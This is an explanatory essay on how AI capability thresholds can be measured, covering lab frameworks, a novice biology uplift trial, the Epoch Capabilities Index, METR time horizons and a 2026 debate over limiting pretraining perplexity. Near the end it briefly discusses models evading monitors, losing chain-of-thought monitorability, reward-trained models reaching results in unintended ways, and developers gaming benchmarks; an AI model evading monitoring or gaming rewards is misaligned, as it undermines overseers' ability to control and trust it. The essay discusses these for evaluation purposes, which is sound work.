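| **Performance on a named task** | OpenAI: a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target |
| **Uplift to people** | Anthropic: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons |
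| **Speed of AI research** | OpenAI: AI progress that took a given time in 2024 now takes a fifth of that time, for several months |
| **AI against human ability** | Google DeepMind: a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

A threshold for one task needs the fewest assumptions. Evaluators set up a target, let the model attack it and record whether the attack succeeds. The main difficulty is wording the threshold, because a target that counted as well defended in 2025 may be easy two years later.

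Google DeepMind's condition about cost is important because, without it, a company could reach the threshold by running a mediocre model at a thousand times the price of a research team. That would reflect the company's budget rather than the model's capability. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

OpenAI's threshold for research speed compares the company with its own past. This keeps the goal fixed but brings back the problem of joint credit, because a lab that progresses faster has usually also bought more chips and hired more people. The share of research that AI performs also doesn't determine how much AI speeds research up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for writing code and 40 for waiting while models train. If AI does all the coding instantly, the project still takes 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times,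 which is half of what OpenAI's threshold requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs. Converting that figure into a speed-up also requires knowing how long the remaining work takes.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than people without one. Hong and colleagues measured it in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Both groups attempted the same tasks, which resembled steps in producing a virus.

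Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is about as well defined as a comparison of power can be. The researchers chose the goal and judged everybody by the same standard, so they didn't have to normalize the participants' preferences. The internet group, half of the participants, had no AI and supplied the baseline, so Demski's problem of how to forget about the agent doesn't arise. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in patience, dexterity and prior knowledge.

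The trial also avoids dividing credit between the person and the AI, because it measures only how much the AI adds to what the person can do without it. Adding that uplift to a figure for how much the person adds to the AI would count some of the result twice, as with the sofa carriers.

The number of successes was very small. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's success rate, so the trial can't rule out an effect of that size. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

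Even a much larger trial of this kind would measure uplift only for novices. An expert might gain less from a model because she already knows most of what it can tell her, or more because she asks better questions and notices wrong answers. Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for helping capable teams to make novel weapons, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about whether a model meets it. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The participants also had a laboratory and supplies, and nobody was trying to stop them. A real attacker would have to get the materials from suppliers who may check their customers.

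The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, whereas the control group in this trial used the internet of 2025. Suppose a novice's chance of success at some task was 10% with the tools of 2021, and each year's AI adds 4 points. If the control group always has the previous year's AI, every trial will measure an uplift of 4 points, and a threshold of 10 points will never be crossed. If the baseline stays fixed at 2021, the third year's AI crosses it with an uplift of 12 points. The fixed baseline shows how far the danger has grown in total, while the moving one shows how much a single release adds, which a developer needs to know if rivals have already released something similar.

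### When the other side responds

Google DeepMind also has a manipulation threshold, for models that can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Researchers can test this in a randomized trial too, but the result will depend on who takes part and what they know. Suppose model A changes the minds of 10% of people who have had no warning and 2% of those who know they are talking to a persuasive AI, while for model B the figures are 6% and 5%. B would overtake A as the more manipulative model once the public learned to be careful.

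A threshold for bargaining would have the same problem. Its designers would also have to choose whether to measure how well a model creates value or how well it claims value, since models that are good at one are often poor at the other.

Attack and defence in computer security come closer to a zero-sum game, because a successful break-in benefits the attacker and harms the defender. But their interests aren't perfectly opposed. If a gang locks a hospital's files, both sides may prefer a ransom payment to the loss of the data. It still makes sense to ask how well a defender does against the best attack, just as it makes sense to ask how exploitable a chess program is.

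The trouble is that uplift to attackers depends on what defenders have. Suppose these are the chances that an attack succeeds:

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker without AI** | 10% | 3% |
| **Attacker with AI** | 40% | 12% |

AI raises the attacker's chance of success by 30 percentage points against a defender who lacks it, but by only 9 against one who has it. If both sides get it, the chance rises from 10% to 12%. A test against a fixed set of targets measures something like the 30-point increase. That figure applies to the weeks between a model's release and the day defenders have used it to repair their systems, but not to the long run. Even for those weeks, it could be too low if the testers found only some of the model's best attacks.

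A score for one agent doesn't determine what many copies can do together. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each independent attempt, while model B always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the others. B scores five times as high in a test with one attempt per problem. But if 100 copies of A try a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99^100), while 100 copies of B still solve only 5% of problems. This comparison assumes that somebody can recognize a correct answer. Copies that must divide up a task also need to cooperate, which testing one agent doesn't measure.

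### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers could set one threshold on a general scale of ability instead of a separate threshold for every danger. The best-known such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI publishes. It combines many standard tests for AI models, called benchmarks.

A single benchmark can't serve as a long-term scale because it is informative only for a while. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

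Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method that joins such tests together. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, *D*. Each benchmark also has a slope, *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Ho and colleagues use a formula with the same shape as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%, just as two chess players with equal ratings should each score half the points. A fitting procedure finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match the recorded scores. Two models can therefore get comparable numbers even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks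 they were tested on.

The main difference from Elo is that each benchmark has its own slope, whereas Elo uses the same slope for every pair of players, about 0.0058 per rating point in this notation. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.4 and the other 0.1. A model at 140 scores 2% on the steep benchmark and 27% on the shallow one, while a model at 160 scores 98% on the steep one and 73% on the shallow one. Which benchmark is harder therefore depends on the model's capability.

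Like Elo, the index relies on the assumption that one number describes each competitor, an assumption Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. A model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere may get a low score. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

The zero point and unit of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary, as they are for utility. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 improves on GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would not be meaningful to call that model 7% more capable than GPT-5, because the percentage depends on where the zero point is set.

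Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the highest score in Epoch AI's data on the leading models, at 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7. Their 90% confidence intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9, overlap almost completely, so the scores don't establish which model is better. The data doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.2. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

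The index has no maximum, but scores on the benchmarks behind it can't exceed 100%. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model rated 170 should score 98.2% and one rated 180 should score 99.8%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. When a model gets nearly everything right, the index gives only a lower limit on how far the model is above the tests, until someone writes harder ones.

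A steeper trend in the index also doesn't show what caused it, which matters for thresholds on research speed. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar change in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, although nobody had explained OpenAI's earlier one that way. Nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had reached the same stage later. If so, an evaluator who credited the whole acceleration to these agents would overestimate how close the company was to a research threshold.

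### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI found that 5 points on its index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If that relationship held, an annual gain of 14 points would multiply the horizon by about seven.

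METR also fits a logistic curve, this time to the logarithm of task length. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Two models can change places if the evaluator asks for 80% reliability instead of 50%:

| Model | β | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
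|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| **B** | 2 | 6 hours | 3 hours |

Someone who can check the results and discard the failures, or an attacker who needs to succeed only once, might care more about the 50% figure. The 80% figure, or a higher one, should matter more to someone who hands over a task and doesn't check the result.

Hours have a natural zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. But the model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, since a two-hour task may be much more than twice as hard as a one-hour task, or hardly harder at all. The numbers also depend on the people whose work METR times. If they had been unfamiliar with the software and taken twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double. The order of the models would stay the same, but they would reach a threshold of, say, 40 hours sooner.

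Practical constraints limit how long the test tasks can be. To test whether a model can do a month's work, someone has to set month-long tasks and pay several experts to complete them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

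Later that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure, perplexity, which doesn't run out of hard questions. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and its loss is the average of −log₂(probability) over the fragments that actually come next. If three successive fragments had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss would be (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, here 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Perplexity and loss rank models in the same order.

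On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data, so loss should track the underlying source of progress whatever techniques developers add later. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He didn't specify where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models had losses below 0.8.

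On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. Their reason is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

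Loss has advantages over the alternatives. Developers can measure it before a model finishes training, and it takes better methods into account, which a limit on computing power doesn't. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated, so a limit at 10^26 would have missed them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

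A limit on loss might also keep models easier to supervise. Developers look for dangerous plans in the reasoning models write before answering. The forum writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. If the relationship is causal, a limit on loss would help preserve one of the main ways of monitoring models, whatever its effect on their general ability.

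Perplexity seems harder to use for measuring the gap between AI and people, which Altman and Brockman want to limit. A person would have to assign probabilities to thousands of fragments of OpenAI's private code. Even a brilliant programmer might do this badly, because writing good code doesn't require guessing somebody else's next few characters. The comparison also depends on which people AI is compared with. A person with AI tools can do far more than one without them, so if the tools count as human ability, each new model raises the standard for the next.

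### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results. The loss describes the model before this stage, so reinforcement learning can't change it. Four OpenAI models show how much the loss misses. Faisal reports the losses and Anthropic's index scores from Kaplan's post, and the last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

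| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below o1 and o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed both of the more capable models. Anthropic's version includes benchmarks of its own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. But the public scores put the four models in the same order, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the result.

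Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. A limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that permitted models are not too capable, and a high loss doesn't guarantee that.

Pretraining loss and Epoch AI's index give different dates for the recent acceleration. The index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 153 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but Mowshowitz found little difference in the two models' pretraining, so the loss alone would not have shown most of that progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

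Kaplan's second objection is that developers could deliberately raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, and −log 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

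The third objection is that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

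To estimate how much a limit would slow progress, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's index score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. So a limit would at most halve the rate of progress, if the same pattern holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain. The data also come from a period without a limit. Under a limit, progress at a fixed loss could be faster if developers moved their money and staff into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

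Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A shared test would solve this, but it would have to stay out of every company's training data. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's curve reflected a growing emphasis on code in training, because the company measures loss on code. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference to his own results.

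### Prediction and steering

The dispute arises because predicting text is different from steering outcomes. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power and a model's loss are both negative logarithms of probabilities. Optimization power uses the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, while loss uses the probability the model gave to a piece of text. A perfect weather forecaster, for example, would have the lowest possible loss but no influence on the weather.

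Prediction helps with steering, because an agent that can foresee the results of its actions can choose better ones. Pachocki is therefore right to treat better prediction as a warning that more powerful agents may follow. But how well a system built on a good predictor steers depends on what else the developer does with that predictor. GPT-4o and o1 show that the same quality of prediction can support very different levels of performance.

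Kaplan would keep publishing loss but base the limits on three other measurements: a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

These come closer to the dangers that the frameworks describe, but they have the weaknesses of the comparisons they rely on. A developer wanting to stay under a limit could try to manipulate a benchmark score as well as a loss, for example by testing the model at weaker settings, which is one reason to want auditors. An estimate of research speed has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. The result of an evasion test depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model fails, it may have become less able to hide, or the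 monitor may have improved, so evaluators would need to run old models against the new monitor to find out which.
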